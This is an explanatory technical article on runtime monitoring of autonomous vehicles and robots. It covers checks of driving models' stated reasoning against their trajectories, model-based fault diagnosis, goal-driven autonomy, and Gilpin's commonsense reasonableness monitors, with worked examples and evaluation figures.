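# Using a system's own explanations to detect anomalous decisions in autonomous vehicles and other robots

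## What it means to check a decision by its reasons

Explanation-based anomaly detection is a way of monitoring robots, especially self-driving cars, in which a program tests whether the reasons given for a decision hold up. It is a form of runtime monitoring, in which software runs alongside a machine and raises an alarm before a mistake does harm. Many runtime monitors measure how far a signal strays from normal. An explanation-based monitor also needs an explanation, meaning a set of stated reasons for an output or action. Those reasons may come from a model of the machine, an outside program, or the machine's own software.

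### From camera image to motion

Engineers have traditionally divided a robot's software into stages. Perception turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, including pedestrians and lane edges. Planning chooses what to do and produces a trajectory, the sequence of positions, headings and speeds for the robot to follow. Control turns the trajectory into steering, braking or motor commands. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes a delivery drone built this way, with a prediction stage between perception and planning that estimates what other vehicles and people will do next.

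Each stage passes the next one a result that a monitor can inspect. *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations* (Gilpin, 2020), a doctoral thesis at MIT, adopts a distinction from software engineering between an error, which is a wrong internal result, and a failure, which is an error with consequences. If perception labels a distant litter bin as a dog for a tenth of a second, that is an error, and it becomes a failure if the car then brakes hard in front of a lorry.

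Some newer robots have no such stages and use one network to map sensor data straight to actions. In driving, the leading form of this design is the vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in images and text and produces robot actions, often with written reasoning. Much of the research on checking such reasoning uses Alpamayo, an open family of driving VLAs from the chip maker NVIDIA. Alpamayo takes in camera images, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. The prompt, reproduced in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026), calls for the reasoning first and then the trajectory. A language component writes a short text that links a driving decision to its causes. This text is the model's stated reasoning, also called its chain of thought. An action component then starts from random noise and refines it step by step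 into values for acceleration and curvature, which convert directly into a trajectory, as *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes.

So the VLA produces a text instead of the intermediate results that a monitor used to inspect. How well the text can replace them depends on how it relates to the motion, which the architecture does not determine. According to *VLADriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for the relation between reasoning and action, Alpamayo's action component uses the visual features as well as the text. The trajectory can therefore be based on what the cameras show, without any influence from the written reasons.

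### Two ideas of an anomaly

In statistics, an anomaly is an observation that differs markedly from most of the data. For a robot, that data is usually what engineers used to train its networks. The common measures Sinha and colleagues list are an input's distance from the training examples and its likelihood under a learned model of them. Engineers often compute these from a network's internal features because raw images have too many dimensions. A monitor then raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. A monitor that works this way, or that compares signals or motion with fixed limits, is a conventional anomaly detector.

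Gilpin defines anomalies as circumstances that a consensus of neighbouring subsystems cannot explain away, rather than as "outliers in some coordinate system". The definition does not depend on how often the situation occurs. If a subsystem's explanation is inadequate or inappropriate, the machine should correct or disable that subsystem.

Either kind of anomaly can occur without the other. For example, a car might follow a lorry carrying unlit traffic lights. Hardly any training set contains such an image, so a conventional detector should give it a high anomaly score. But if the car keeps its distance and drives on, its decision is right and easy to explain: the lights are off, they move with the lorry, and they don't control a junction.

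The opposite case happened in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The facts come from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigators. It was a clear, dry morning, in daylight. A driverless Waymo car met a school bus that was picking up children, with its red lights strobing and two stop arms out. The car stopped, and its software sent a question to a remote assistant: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Nothing about the scene was exotic, and Waymo knew of the problem: it had announced a recall over school buses in December and, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported, believed that its recent software fixes were sufficient.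 (The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.)

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the same mismatch. Let f be a network and Ω(x) the correct answer for an input x. The network's scope is the set of inputs for which f(x) = Ω(x). An ideal monitor raises an alarm for every input outside the scope and for none inside it. An ideal outlier detector raises an alarm for every input that doesn't resemble the training data and for no others, regardless of whether f(x) is correct.

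In one of their examples, an image classifier got 93.7% of a standard set of small photographs right, and 80.4% after the researchers doubled the brightness. A detector that flagged every brightened picture and no original would separate unusual from usual perfectly. Yet about four in five of its alarms would be false, because the classifier got those pictures right, and it would miss the six or so originals in every hundred that the classifier got wrong. The pictures show cats and trucks rather than roads, but the argument does not depend on the subject. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts the same standard and adds that even the training data usually contain inputs that the network misclassifies.

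A monitor should therefore catch anomalous decisions, meaning outputs or actions that are wrong or unreasonable in their situation, whether or not the situation is rare. Rarity and the lack of an adequate explanation are both imperfect signs of such a decision, though the lack of an explanation is probably the better one. Gilpin's implementation treats an output as unreasonable if no available data trigger a rule that concludes "reasonable", so it can't distinguish a sensible action for which nobody wrote a rule from a senseless one. A monitor may also accept an explanation for a decision that is arguably wrong. Gilpin gives the example of a driver who glides through a stop sign because no one is around. She considers that explanation reasonable and doesn't call the behaviour a failure, though she would have the machine record it. A traffic court might well disagree. Whether an explanation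 is adequate depends on whose rules and priorities the monitor contains.

### Five tests for one explanation

A monitor that sees only a trajectory can score how unusual it is, compare it with speed limits, or predict whether it ends in a collision. If the system also gives a reason, such as "because the light is red," the monitor can also check that a traffic light is present, that it shows red, that it applies to this lane, and that red is a reason to stop. Each of these claims can be false while the others are true, and each has its own evidence, so a failed check also suggests where the fault lies. In Austin, the decisive claim was that the bus had no active signals, and the car's camera images were the obvious evidence to test it against. A human made that claim, but the method still applies, since Gilpin intends her monitors to cover every subsystem, including people.

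*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), a study of Alpamayo's reasoning, gives the example "stop because the light is red". Suppose a car's VLA writes this when the car is travelling at 40 km/h, 30 metres before a stop line. Five tests apply.

1. Are the claims about the scene true? The images must show a traffic light, and it must be red. If the red glow comes from a shop sign, the explanation lacks grounding, the property that what it states about the scene is true and has support in the sensor input.

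2. Do the claims support the action? The light may be red but govern only the left-turn lane, while the car is going straight on. *CausalDriveBench* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for driving models, uses the word "dormant" for things that are visible but do not currently affect the driving. A true statement about a dormant object is no reason to stop.

3. Is the action acceptable? Let the light be red and apply to the car's lane, but put a railway crossing just short of the stop line, so that a car halting there stands with its rear wheels on the rails. The reason is fine and the action is dangerous.

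4. Does the motion match? Steady braking at about 2 metres per second squared brings this car to rest at the line in 5.4 seconds. Alpamayo 1.5 plans 6.4 seconds ahead, so its planned speeds should reach zero before the trajectory ends. If the car is still doing 35 km/h at that point, text and plan disagree. The property at stake is reasoning-action consistency, and a monitor can also test it against the speed the car actually drives, which would expose a brake fault.

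5. Did these reasons cause the action? Suppose a van has already stopped ahead, and the model would have stopped behind it whatever the light showed. The first four tests all pass, and the explanation still lacks faithfulness: it does not reflect what caused the action. To find out, someone has to change the light in the image, or the words in the text, and see whether the plan changes.

The first four tests map closely onto the scheme that Yu and colleagues use. They define the reliability of a text c, given the observations o, as Reliable(c, o) = G(c, o) ∧ S(m(c), o) ∧ L(c, o), where G is grounding, S is the safety of the manoeuvre m(c) that the text proposes, and L is logical coherence, which includes whether the claims justify the manoeuvre. They compare the text with the trajectory only if all three conditions hold. This order matters because a trajectory can agree with a text about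 a red light that does not exist, or disagree with a bad text because the trajectory is the better of the two. An alarm from the fourth test alone therefore does not show whether the text or the trajectory is at fault.

A decision can fail the fifth test without being anomalous. Stopping behind the van at a red light was correct, but the explanation is a less reliable guide to what the vehicle will do at the next junction, where the light is red and there is no van. Yu and colleagues also cite earlier work showing that stated reasoning can be a rationalization rather than the real decision process. A text that rationalizes a plan will tend to agree with it, and so pass the fourth test easily. A later section covers the evidence on how often this happens in driving models.

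### Who supplies the reasons

The five tests need different access depending on where the explanation comes from.

An explanation can come from a model of the machine, which is a description engineers write of how its parts affect one another. Gilpin used mechanical and physics models of a car to explain recorded drives, including a skid, from the messages that the car's components exchange. This method requires design knowledge and the internal logs, but no text from the car's software. The fifth test is then whether the chain of causes in the engineers' model is the one that operated in the real car.

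An outside monitor can also build the explanation. A reasonableness monitor, for instance, checks one subsystem's output against commonsense knowledge and rules, and gives reasons for its verdict. It needs the output in a form its rules can use, such as the label "pedestrian" with a size and a position. Gilpin recommends it for opaque neural networks because it does not need access to the subsystem's internals. But its reasons don't explain why the network chose the label, so the monitor can correctly judge a label reasonable even when the network arrived at it by luck.

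Only stated reasoning is presented as the system's own account. Anyone who has the text, the sensor record and the trajectory can run the first four tests on it, given enough knowledge of the road and the traffic rules. For the fifth test, *VLADriveBench* replaces the text that Alpamayo wrote with different text, leaves the visual features unchanged, and lets the action component compute a new trajectory. As a control, it also puts the original text back in the same way and, with the random seed fixed, gets exactly the original trajectory. This test requires the model's weights or the cooperation of whoever holds them, so an accident investigator with only the car's logs could not run it.

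### Counting right and wrong alarms

Almost every evaluation of a monitor uses precision and recall. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases that raise an alarm. A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no true case, and a miss is a true case that raises no alarm.

Yu and colleagues supply a convenient set of counts. They judged by hand 100 pairs of text and trajectory from Alpamayo 1.5, all with reliable texts, and recorded whether the trajectory matched the text and whether it was safe. Treat every mismatch as an alarm and every unsafe trajectory as a true case:

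| | Unsafe trajectory | Safe trajectory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm: text and trajectory disagree | 7 | 19 | 26 |
| No alarm: they agree | 2 | 72 | 74 |
| Total | 9 | 91 | 100 |

Precision is 7 out of 26, or 27%, and recall is 7 out of 9, or 78%. Researchers often combine the two into their harmonic mean, F1, which is 0.40 here. The "alarms" in this table are human judgements, so the figures measure how well inconsistency predicts danger, not how well any program detects inconsistency.

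A monitor's precision depends on what it is meant to detect. If the aim is to find disagreement between text and plan, the 19 entries in the upper middle cell are correct detections rather than false alarms, even though they were harmless. Precision figures from two evaluations of the same monitor can therefore measure different things.

Precision also falls when unsafe plans are rare. The researchers picked their scenes for variety, and there is no reason to think that 9% of a car's plans on ordinary roads are unsafe. If the real figure were 1 in 1,000 and the check performed as it did in the table, 100 out of 100,000 plans would be unsafe. The check would catch about 78 of them and raise nearly 21,000 false alarms, a precision below half a percent. That is too many false alarms to let the check trigger hard braking, but an engineer might still use it to decide which recordings to look at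 first.

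## Detecting faults when a model of the machine cannot explain its behaviour

In the 1980s, researchers showed how a program can find the broken part of a machine from its design and a few sensor readings. In this method, called model-based diagnosis, engineers describe how each part behaves when it works. The program assumes that every part works, derives what the sensors should show, and checks whether the actual readings are consistent with that. If they aren't, at least one part is broken.

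Two papers in *Artificial Intelligence* set out the method. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) supplied the logic, and *Diagnosing Multiple Faults* (de Kleer and Williams, 1987) presented a program that diagnosed digital circuits. Reiter contrasts his approach with expert systems such as MYCIN, a medical program whose rules encoded doctors' experience of which causes usually produce which symptoms. Diagnosis from a design does not need such experience, so it can in principle find a fault that nobody has seen before.

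### From a contradiction to a faulty part

Reiter describes a machine by a set of logical sentences SD (the system description), a finite list COMPONENTS, and a set of observations OBS. AB(c) means that component c is abnormal, so ¬AB(c) is the assumption that c works. The machine has a fault if

SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c) | c ∈ COMPONENTS}

is inconsistent. A conflict is a set of components that cannot all be working, given SD and OBS. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components for which the following holds: if these are abnormal and all the others are normal, the contradiction disappears. "Minimal" means that no smaller set inside it would do.

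Every conflict contains at least one faulty part, so a diagnosis must include a member of each conflict. A set that does this is called a hitting set. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still uses this result to link diagnoses and conflicts.

Take a car with a brake, a wheel-speed sensor and a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. The system description has three rules:

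- If someone presses the brake and the brake works, the car slows.
- If the wheel sensor works, its reading falls exactly when the car slows.
- If the lidar works, it shows the car slowing exactly when the car slows.

The driver presses the brake, but the wheel-speed reading does not fall. If the brake and the wheel sensor were both working, it would fall, so at least one of them must be faulty. This makes {brake, wheel sensor} a conflict, with two possible diagnoses, {brake} and {wheel sensor}. The evidence so far does not favour either one.

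Then the lidar shows the car slowing. This contradicts the wheel sensor whatever the brake is doing, which adds the conflict {wheel sensor, lidar}.

| Parts assumed faulty | Hits {brake, wheel sensor} | Hits {wheel sensor, lidar} |
|---|---|---|
| none | no | no |
| brake | yes | no |
| lidar | no | yes |
| wheel sensor | yes | yes |
| brake and lidar | yes | yes |

The minimal diagnoses are now {wheel sensor} and {brake, lidar}. The brake may still be broken, but only if the lidar is wrong too. The three remaining combinations all contain the wheel sensor plus something unnecessary, so they are not minimal.

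The lidar reading changed the diagnosis even though it was just what a working brake should produce. The same thing happens in de Kleer and Williams' example circuit, where three multipliers feed two adders. For the chosen inputs both outputs should be 12, but the first is 10 and only the second is 12. A program that reasons backwards from the wrong first output, assuming that four of the five parts work, gets 10 for the second output too. The correct reading of 12 contradicts this, so those four parts cannot all be working. This conflict and the one from the first output cut the 32 combinations of working and broken parts down to those whose broken parts include one of four minimal sets.

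Their program, GDE (for "general diagnostic engine"), also chooses what to measure next. It starts from a failure probability for each component and picks the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty about which parts have failed. Suppose that each part of the car fails independently on one trip in a thousand. A lone wheel-sensor fault is then about a thousand times as likely as a double fault in brake and lidar. It would make sense to read an accelerometer next, since if it also shows the car slowing, a broken brake requires three simultaneous faults. But a car shouldn't simply act on the most probable diagnosis, because the unlikely one could kill someone, and the brake and the lidar might share a power supply, in which case their failures are not independent.

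### What the method takes for granted

De Kleer and Williams assume the model is correct when troubleshooting, so they treat every difference between prediction and observation as a malfunction. But the first rule above is false on a steep descent, where a working brake may only hold the speed steady. Before the lidar reading comes in, the program would report a broken brake or sensor in a car with no fault. An engineer can add the slope to the rule, but has to think of this case first.

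The model needs no description of how parts fail. AB(brake) means only that the rule for a working brake no longer applies, whether the brake is weak, stuck or disconnected. The model can therefore cover unforeseen faults, but the explanation is vague. For example, the diagnosis {wheel sensor} removes the contradiction but can't be used to predict what the broken sensor will read next.

GDE also assumes that a quantity keeps its measured value, which excludes intermittent faults and components whose behaviour depends on time. This severely limits its use on a moving car with a loose connector. *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults* (Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu) extends the method to intermittent faults in machines that move objects, such as printers and manufacturing lines.

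Reiter's approach is also limited by computation, because no procedure can decide consistency for every set of sentences in first-order logic, the language he starts with. Consistency is decidable, though, for switching circuits and many other practical systems. Smith and Wilkerson co-wrote a correction showing that Reiter's algorithm for listing the diagnoses could miss some of them.

### Explaining a simulated skid

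Gilpin applied this style of reasoning to cars, to explain accidents to the police, insurers and the people harmed. Her method uses the log of the CAN bus, the internal network on which a car's control units report their state. She and her collaborators built a simulated car in a game engine, and she drove it around a model of a motorway interchange. Four of the runs reproduced an oversteering skid, in which the rear wheels lose grip while the front wheels keep it.

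The simulation records nine readings every 5 milliseconds. Gilpin's program smooths them and uses simple rules to find changes, such as the car starting to brake. Successive snapshots that satisfy a rule form an interval. The program then combines intervals using a standard set of relations in time, such as "before", "overlaps" and "during", to find events like braking during a turn. Her summary of one skid has thirteen lines and covers about thirteen seconds, or some 24,000 readings at that rate. In one line the driver brakes at 0.35, and in the next, 60 milliseconds later, the driver-assistance system brakes at 0.4. An investigator needs that distinction to divide responsibility between the human and the machine.

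Next, the program replaces numbers with descriptions of change. It labels brake pressure over an interval as "increasing", "decreasing", "no change" or "unknown". Gilpin takes this scheme from de Kleer's doctoral thesis and adds similar vocabularies for actions (tightening, loosening), directions and magnitudes. These descriptions are the input to two models, one of the car's mechanical parts and one of the forces on its wheels.

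Both models consist of cells and propagators. A cell holds the available information about one quantity, such as the pressure in a tyre. A propagator is a small program that connects cells. It deduces what it can from some cells and adds the result to others, along with a record of what the deduction depended on. One propagator makes wheel rotation the inverse of tyre pressure, because a soft tyre has a smaller rolling radius and must turn faster to cover the same ground. Deductions can also run from outputs back to inputs. If a deduced value differs from a logged value, either the model is inadequate or a part has failed.

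Because each value carries its support, a user can ask for the reasons behind it. For an interval of normal braking, the mechanical model reports that the hydraulic pressure in the anti-lock brakes is increasing. It gives the front-brake pressure and the brake booster as the inputs and traces both to a brake change in the log. For the skid, the physics model gives this chain, here in paraphrase:

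1. The force on the rear wheels decreased, and its magnitude exceeds the threshold for traction.
2. The rear wheels lost traction, so friction where the tyres touch the road must have decreased.
3. So the normal forces, which press the tyres onto the road, must have decreased.
4. This is consistent with the accelerometers.

The reasoning works backwards from an effect to the cause that would explain it. The output ends with a summary of the normal force at each wheel, which rose at the right front and fell at the other three. The summary for an ordinary left turn, which the model labels as safe, differs only at the right rear wheel, where the force rose. An investigator could therefore ask about that wheel in particular, which an alarm that reported only a skid would not allow.

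Step 4 is weaker support than it appears, because the physics model uses the car's accelerations as input. Agreement with the accelerometers shows that the calculation is consistent with that input, but it isn't an independent check.

Gilpin lists the main limits herself. The data are simulated and cannot represent every failure. The two models are separate, so they can't settle whether a car is slowing because of its brakes, a hill or both. The explanations come after the event, and a moving car would need faster code that updates them as it drives. Her evaluation consists of examples, with no precision or recall, and the outputs she prints concern normal braking, a skid and a left turn, none of them a broken component. So the chapter shows that such models can produce readable causes for a car's motion, while their value as fault detectors remains untested. It also has a small instance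 of the modelling risk: according to the text, a brake reading of 0 means that the brakes are off, but the printed rule treats 0 as braking. (Gilpin later puts qualitative descriptions of this kind to use in a monitor for the whole vehicle.)

### When the cause lies outside the machine

A robot can behave unexpectedly even when all its parts work, because its surroundings differ from what its planner assumed. In May 2005, NASA's Opportunity rover was crossing a dune on Mars and moved less than its operators expected. They could not fully observe the ground around it, but they inferred that it had sunk into loose soil and made a new plan to get it out. Checking only the rover's components would have missed the cause.

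*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) describes a way for software agents to respond to such surprises. In goal-driven autonomy, an agent's plan includes expectations about what it will observe. When an observation differs, the agent searches for an explanation, which may lead it to adopt a new goal. Suppose a ship escorting a convoy loses contact with a freighter. If the best explanation is a submarine, finding the submarine may matter more than keeping to the route.

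ARTUE, an agent developed by Molineaux and colleagues, combines planning, explanation and goal management. Hand-written rules determine which situations call for which goals, so the agent depends on its designers to anticipate the kinds of situation it will face. In tests in a US Navy training simulation, the researchers found each component necessary to the agent's performance.

*DISCOVERHISTORY* (Molineaux, Kuter and Klenk, 2012) describes the search for an explanation in detail. An explanation is a partially ordered history of the agent's observations and actions, plus unobserved events that would have happened between them. An inconsistency arises when one step of the history leaves a fact true and the next relevant step requires it to be false. The algorithm can repair an inconsistency by adding an event, removing an event that it had wrongly predicted, or assuming that some hidden fact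 was different from the start.

In one example, a rover tries to drive from location L0 to L1 and then observes that it is still at L0. Adding a second, unseen move to the history would create a new inconsistency, because the rover can move only while it is attempting to, and by then the attempt is over. The algorithm can instead remove the predicted move, but it must then explain why the move didn't happen. One precondition for moving is that there is no pit at L0. Pits are unobservable, so the algorithm can assume that one was there all along, which leaves no contradictions. Among the possible histories, it prefers those that need the fewest changes to the original account, much as Reiter prefers diagnoses without superfluous faults.

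The researchers compared an agent that used this algorithm with an otherwise identical one that replanned after a surprise without explaining it. They generated 25 random problems in each of two simulated domains. In the first, three rovers crossed a grid with hidden sand, pits and wind. In the second, three satellites had to take eight images despite hidden malfunctions and exploding stars.

| Domain | Goals completed without explanation | Goals completed with explanation |
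|---|---|---|
| Rovers | 65.3% | 78.7% |
| Satellites | 52.5% | 76.0% |

Both differences were statistically significant. For the rovers, the percentages correspond to 49 and 59 goals out of 75. With no hidden obstacles, both agents completed all their goals. When the researchers raised the probability of each hidden condition at a location from 10% to 30%, the explaining agent completed about 50% more goals than the other. One would expect this pattern if the explanations themselves produced the gain.

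The agent made new plans for its original tasks but never formed a new goal, so the result is narrower than full goal-driven autonomy. The researchers also designed both domains so that hidden facts would trigger events, and gave the agent the correct rules for those events. They measured whether the agent completed its goals, not whether its explanations were correct. The agent sometimes adopts a wrong history and revises it when later observations contradict it.

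If the algorithm finds no consistent history within its search limit, it discards the old one and starts again from the latest observation. This may be the most interesting case for monitoring, since it suggests that the model itself is missing something. Molineaux and Aha, who extended the algorithm to settings with several agents, point to work that uses these unresolvable inconsistencies to learn the missing conditions.

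### Why a neural network does not fit

All these methods require someone to write down what a part does when it works. This takes a line or two for a brake or an adder, but nobody can do it for the millions of learned weights in a network that recognizes pedestrians. Gilpin adds that a subsystem may also be a trade secret, so the monitor may lack a description of its mechanism even when one could be written.

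An engineer could treat the whole network as one component, with the rule that if it works, its label is correct. A label that contradicts the lidar would then yield the conflict {network, lidar}, and further sensors might narrow the fault to the network. But the diagnosis would not explain why the label was wrong or identify which labels to distrust next.

A more basic problem is that a network can make mistakes without being "abnormal". De Kleer and Williams define troubleshooting as finding where a correctly designed device departs from its design, but a network that mislabels a pedestrian usually hasn't departed from its design. Guérin and colleagues' image classifier made more mistakes on brightened photographs even though its weights hadn't changed, so there was no broken part to find. For subsystems like this, Gilpin checked only whether the output made sense, instead of modelling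 the mechanism.

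## Checking one output against commonsense knowledge

Gilpin intended the reasonableness monitor as a last check for plainly unreasonable outputs, such as a vision network's absurd caption for a camera image. Gilpin built two versions. The first reads sentences about a scene. The second also handles driving plans, and engineers can adapt it to other machines.

In an earlier short paper, *Reasonableness Monitors*, Gilpin proposed that every part of a machine should be able to explain the behaviour of the parts it works with, given the goal they share. If it can't, she takes this as evidence that a part or the communication between parts has failed. The monitors rely on this assumption, which leads to some of their mistakes.

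### From a sentence to a verdict

A vision network might produce the description "a mailbox crosses the street" after mistaking a child in a blue coat for a mailbox. The monitor first splits the sentence into phrases. It uses a standard language tool to label each word's part of speech, then a set of patterns to pick out the actor ("a mailbox"), the verb ("crosses") and whatever follows.

Next, the monitor reduces the verb to a primitive act. Primitive acts come from Conceptual Dependency, a theory that the AI researcher Roger Schank published in 1972, in which a few basic acts represent the meaning of many verbs. Gilpin uses only the physical ones:

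- MOVE: a thing changes place or moves part of itself.
- PROPEL: a thing strikes another or applies a force to it.
- GRASP: a thing takes hold of another or becomes attached to it.
- INGEST: a thing goes inside another, as in eating.
- EXPEL: a thing comes out of another.

To match the verb with an act, the monitor searches ConceptNet, a free network of everyday knowledge in which labelled links connect words and phrases. An "IsA" link, for instance, leads from "dog" to "animal". Gilpin gave each act one or more anchor words. The anchors for INGEST include "eat" and "drink", because "ingest" has very few links. The monitor chooses the act whose anchor is the fewest IsA links away from the verb, so it matches "cross" with MOVE.

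The monitor then sorts the actor and the object into broad categories, again through ConceptNet. Each category has a list of acts that it may perform and a list of acts that it may undergo. These are the main entries:

| Category | May perform | May undergo |
|---|---|---|
| Person | all five acts | GRASP, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Animal | all five acts | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Vehicle | all five acts | MOVE, PROPEL |
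| Object | GRASP | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Plant | none | GRASP, INGEST, MOVE, PROPEL |
| Weather | PROPEL | none |

A mailbox is an object, and objects may not perform MOVE. The monitor therefore labels the description unreasonable and gives the broken constraint as the reason, which is that an object can't move on its own. A description can also be unreasonable because of the thing acted on. In "a man pushes the wind", the man may perform PROPEL, but the wind doesn't belong to any category that may undergo it.

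These constraints are loose enough to accept a van eating a mailbox, since vehicles may perform INGEST and objects may undergo it. Gilpin chose broad categories, which keep the table short but let some absurd sentences through.

If the description is changed to "a mailbox crosses the street in a hurricane", the monitor stores "in a hurricane" as context. Gilpin hand-coded hurricanes, tornadoes, floods and earthquakes as extreme conditions that can move things. The monitor then changes the act from MOVE to PROPEL, with the storm supplying the force. Weather may perform PROPEL and objects may undergo it, so the verdict changes to reasonable.

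That answer is right if there is a hurricane. But the monitor has no weather data, and its only evidence of the hurricane is the same sentence that describes the mailbox. If a network wrongly reported both on a calm day, its output would still pass the check.

### Logs and driving rules

The first version works only for sentences. For the second, which Gilpin and Kagal (2019), in *A Self-Monitoring Framework for Opaque Machines*, describe briefly and the thesis describes at more length, the input is a log in RDF, a web standard for writing data as triples of subject, predicate and object. Gilpin's example is a wall crossing the street:

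| Subject | Predicate | Object |
|---|---|---|
| my_actor | phrase | "a wall" |
| my_object | phrase | "the street" |
| move | actor | my_actor |
| move | object | my_object |
| move | verb | "cross" |

A planner's log has the same form but contains two states, the previous one and the planned next one. It can include actions such as yielding, turning and stopping, along with traffic lights, pedestrians and weather.

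The rules are written in AIR, a language for reasoning over RDF data. Its name stands for "AMORD in RDF", after AMORD, a 1970s problem solver that de Kleer helped write. Like AMORD, AIR records which facts and rules led to each conclusion, and the monitor builds its explanation from this record. For instance, if the pedestrian rule and the speed rule both apply, the monitor combines their descriptions and reports that moving is unreasonable because there is a pedestrian in the road.

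For scene descriptions, the rules are Schank's constraints on the primitive acts. For driving plans, Gilpin took the rules from the Massachusetts driver's manual. A script flagged sentences that contained words such as "if", "then" or "because" as probable rules, and a parser turned them into AIR. This produced 221 rules, and she kept 90 after checking them by hand. A keyword search can miss an instruction like "stop at a red light", which contains none of those words.

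Even a correct manual may be too general. Massachusetts allows drivers to turn right on red, but according to Gilpin most junctions in the Boston area forbid it. A monitor that used only the state rule would approve an illegal turn at those junctions.

Writing the rules down also introduces errors. Under one rule in *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems* (Gilpin, 2019), a car violates the safe-driving policy if a pedestrian is in its path and complies if the path is clear. The appendix of the thesis gives this rule correctly, but the main text reverses the two verdicts. Neither version mentions what the car is doing, so even the correct one would, on its own, fault a car that had stopped to let the pedestrian cross. The monitor needs other rules to conclude that waiting is fine.

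To use the monitor on another machine, engineers need a format for its logs, commonsense facts about its domain and rules written in AIR. Gilpin warns that they may have to convert the logs by hand, because her parser may not generalize. She also prefers outputs that don't depend on time.

### How the monitor did in tests

Gilpin had no deployed system to test, so she wrote her own test cases from interviews with potential customers. One set contained 100 scene descriptions, half of them reasonable and half unreasonable. The monitor misclassified 18:

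| Mistake | Caused by the parser | Caused by ConceptNet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable description rejected | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Unreasonable description accepted | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The monitor caught 42 of the 50 unreasonable descriptions, a recall of 84%. It raised 52 alarms in all, so its precision was 81%. That precision depends on an even split between reasonable and unreasonable descriptions, which no working vision network would produce. The false alarm rate is more informative. The monitor rejected 10 of the 50 reasonable descriptions, so a car that generated one reasonable description per second would get a false alarm about every five seconds.

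Also, the monitor's designer wrote the sentences herself, for its first version. Captions from a real network would contain grammar and vocabulary she didn't choose. Of the 18 mistakes, 14 came from missing or bad links in ConceptNet, so better parsing would have prevented at most four.

The second set tested driving plans. Gilpin tested 24 cases by combining four traffic light states (red, yellow, green and none), three motions (forward, turn and stop) and the presence or absence of a pedestrian. The monitor judged all 24 correctly. She expected this because the rules and combinations were few enough to count. The result shows that she encoded the rules as she meant to, but it is little evidence of how the monitor would perform on roads with more combinations. Gilpin and Kagal expect that a working vehicle would need more complex rules, which might make the monitor less accurate.

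One of the sample explanations gives the meaning of a yellow light as "stop if safe" but labels going as unreasonable without accounting for whether the car can stop safely. A car travelling at 50 km/h ten metres before the line should keep going, because even very hard braking takes about 14 metres. The 24 cases contain no speeds or distances, so they can't distinguish this car from one that has plenty of room to stop.

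Gilpin also asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, to rate 40 explanations from 1 ("not convincing") to 5 ("very convincing"). The average rating was 3.94. Explanations of "reasonable" verdicts scored slightly higher than explanations of "unreasonable" ones, and explanations for scene descriptions scored slightly higher than those for driving plans, but neither difference was statistically significant.

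These ratings measure how persuasive the text is. The raters saw only the explanation, with no camera image to check the description against, and the yellow-light explanation probably sounds fine to anyone who doesn't think about braking distance. The published results also don't compare explanations of correct verdicts with explanations of wrong ones. If both kinds scored about 3.9, the explanations would be harmful, because they would make people trust the monitor's mistakes. A more useful study would measure whether reading the explanations helps people notice more of the wrong verdicts.

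### Valid reasoning from a false premise

In one of its mistakes, the monitor judged the description "a hamburger crossing the street" to be reasonable. Its explanation was "A hamburger is an animal that can move on its own."

ConceptNet contained a link from "hamburger" to "food" and another from "food" to "animal". The monitor followed both and classified the hamburger as an animal. Animals may perform MOVE, so by this reasoning the hamburger may cross the street. The reasoning is valid, but the premise that food is an animal is false. Presumably someone added that link because some food comes from animals.

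The explanation helps because anyone who reads it can see the false premise at once, and an engineer can trace that premise to a single link and delete it. A bare verdict of "reasonable" would not reveal the premise. Deleting the link also prevents the same error with other foods, which it would likewise turn into animals. But nobody reads the explanations in a moving car, so the monitor accepts the hamburger, and its valid reasoning does not prevent the error.

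Checking the logic of an explanation is therefore easier than checking its facts. AIR can guarantee that a conclusion follows from the rules and facts, and in this case it did. The monitor has no comparable way to check the facts themselves, and ConceptNet holds far too many for a person to review. Gilpin also points to a deeper mismatch between ConceptNet, whose entries are ordinary words and phrases, and Schank's primitive acts, which he meant to represent concepts independently of any language. When a word has several senses, a chain of links can enter through one sense and continue from another.

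### Plausible falsehoods and unexplained truths

Suppose a network is given an image of an empty street and outputs "a woman crosses the street". The monitor accepts this description because a woman is a person and a person may perform MOVE. The monitor doesn't have access to the image, so it can only test whether the described event could happen. It therefore doesn't establish grounding, one of the five tests for an explanation.

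This is a serious gap because, as Gilpin notes, incorrect captions from real systems tend to describe reasonable scenes that don't match the picture. She did not test the monitor on such captions, and in the 2019 workshop paper she calls checking them against the photo much harder than enforcing her rules. The answer that sent the Waymo car past the school bus in Austin, "No", was also plausible but false. Most school buses on the road at any moment don't have their stop signals on, so a commonsense check would not have flagged that answer.

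The reverse error happens when a description is true but the monitor can't find support for it. For the lorry carrying unlit traffic lights, "A traffic light moves along the motorway" is accurate, but a traffic light is an object and isn't allowed to perform MOVE. Adding "on a lorry" might not help, because the conditions Gilpin wrote by hand are all natural disasters.

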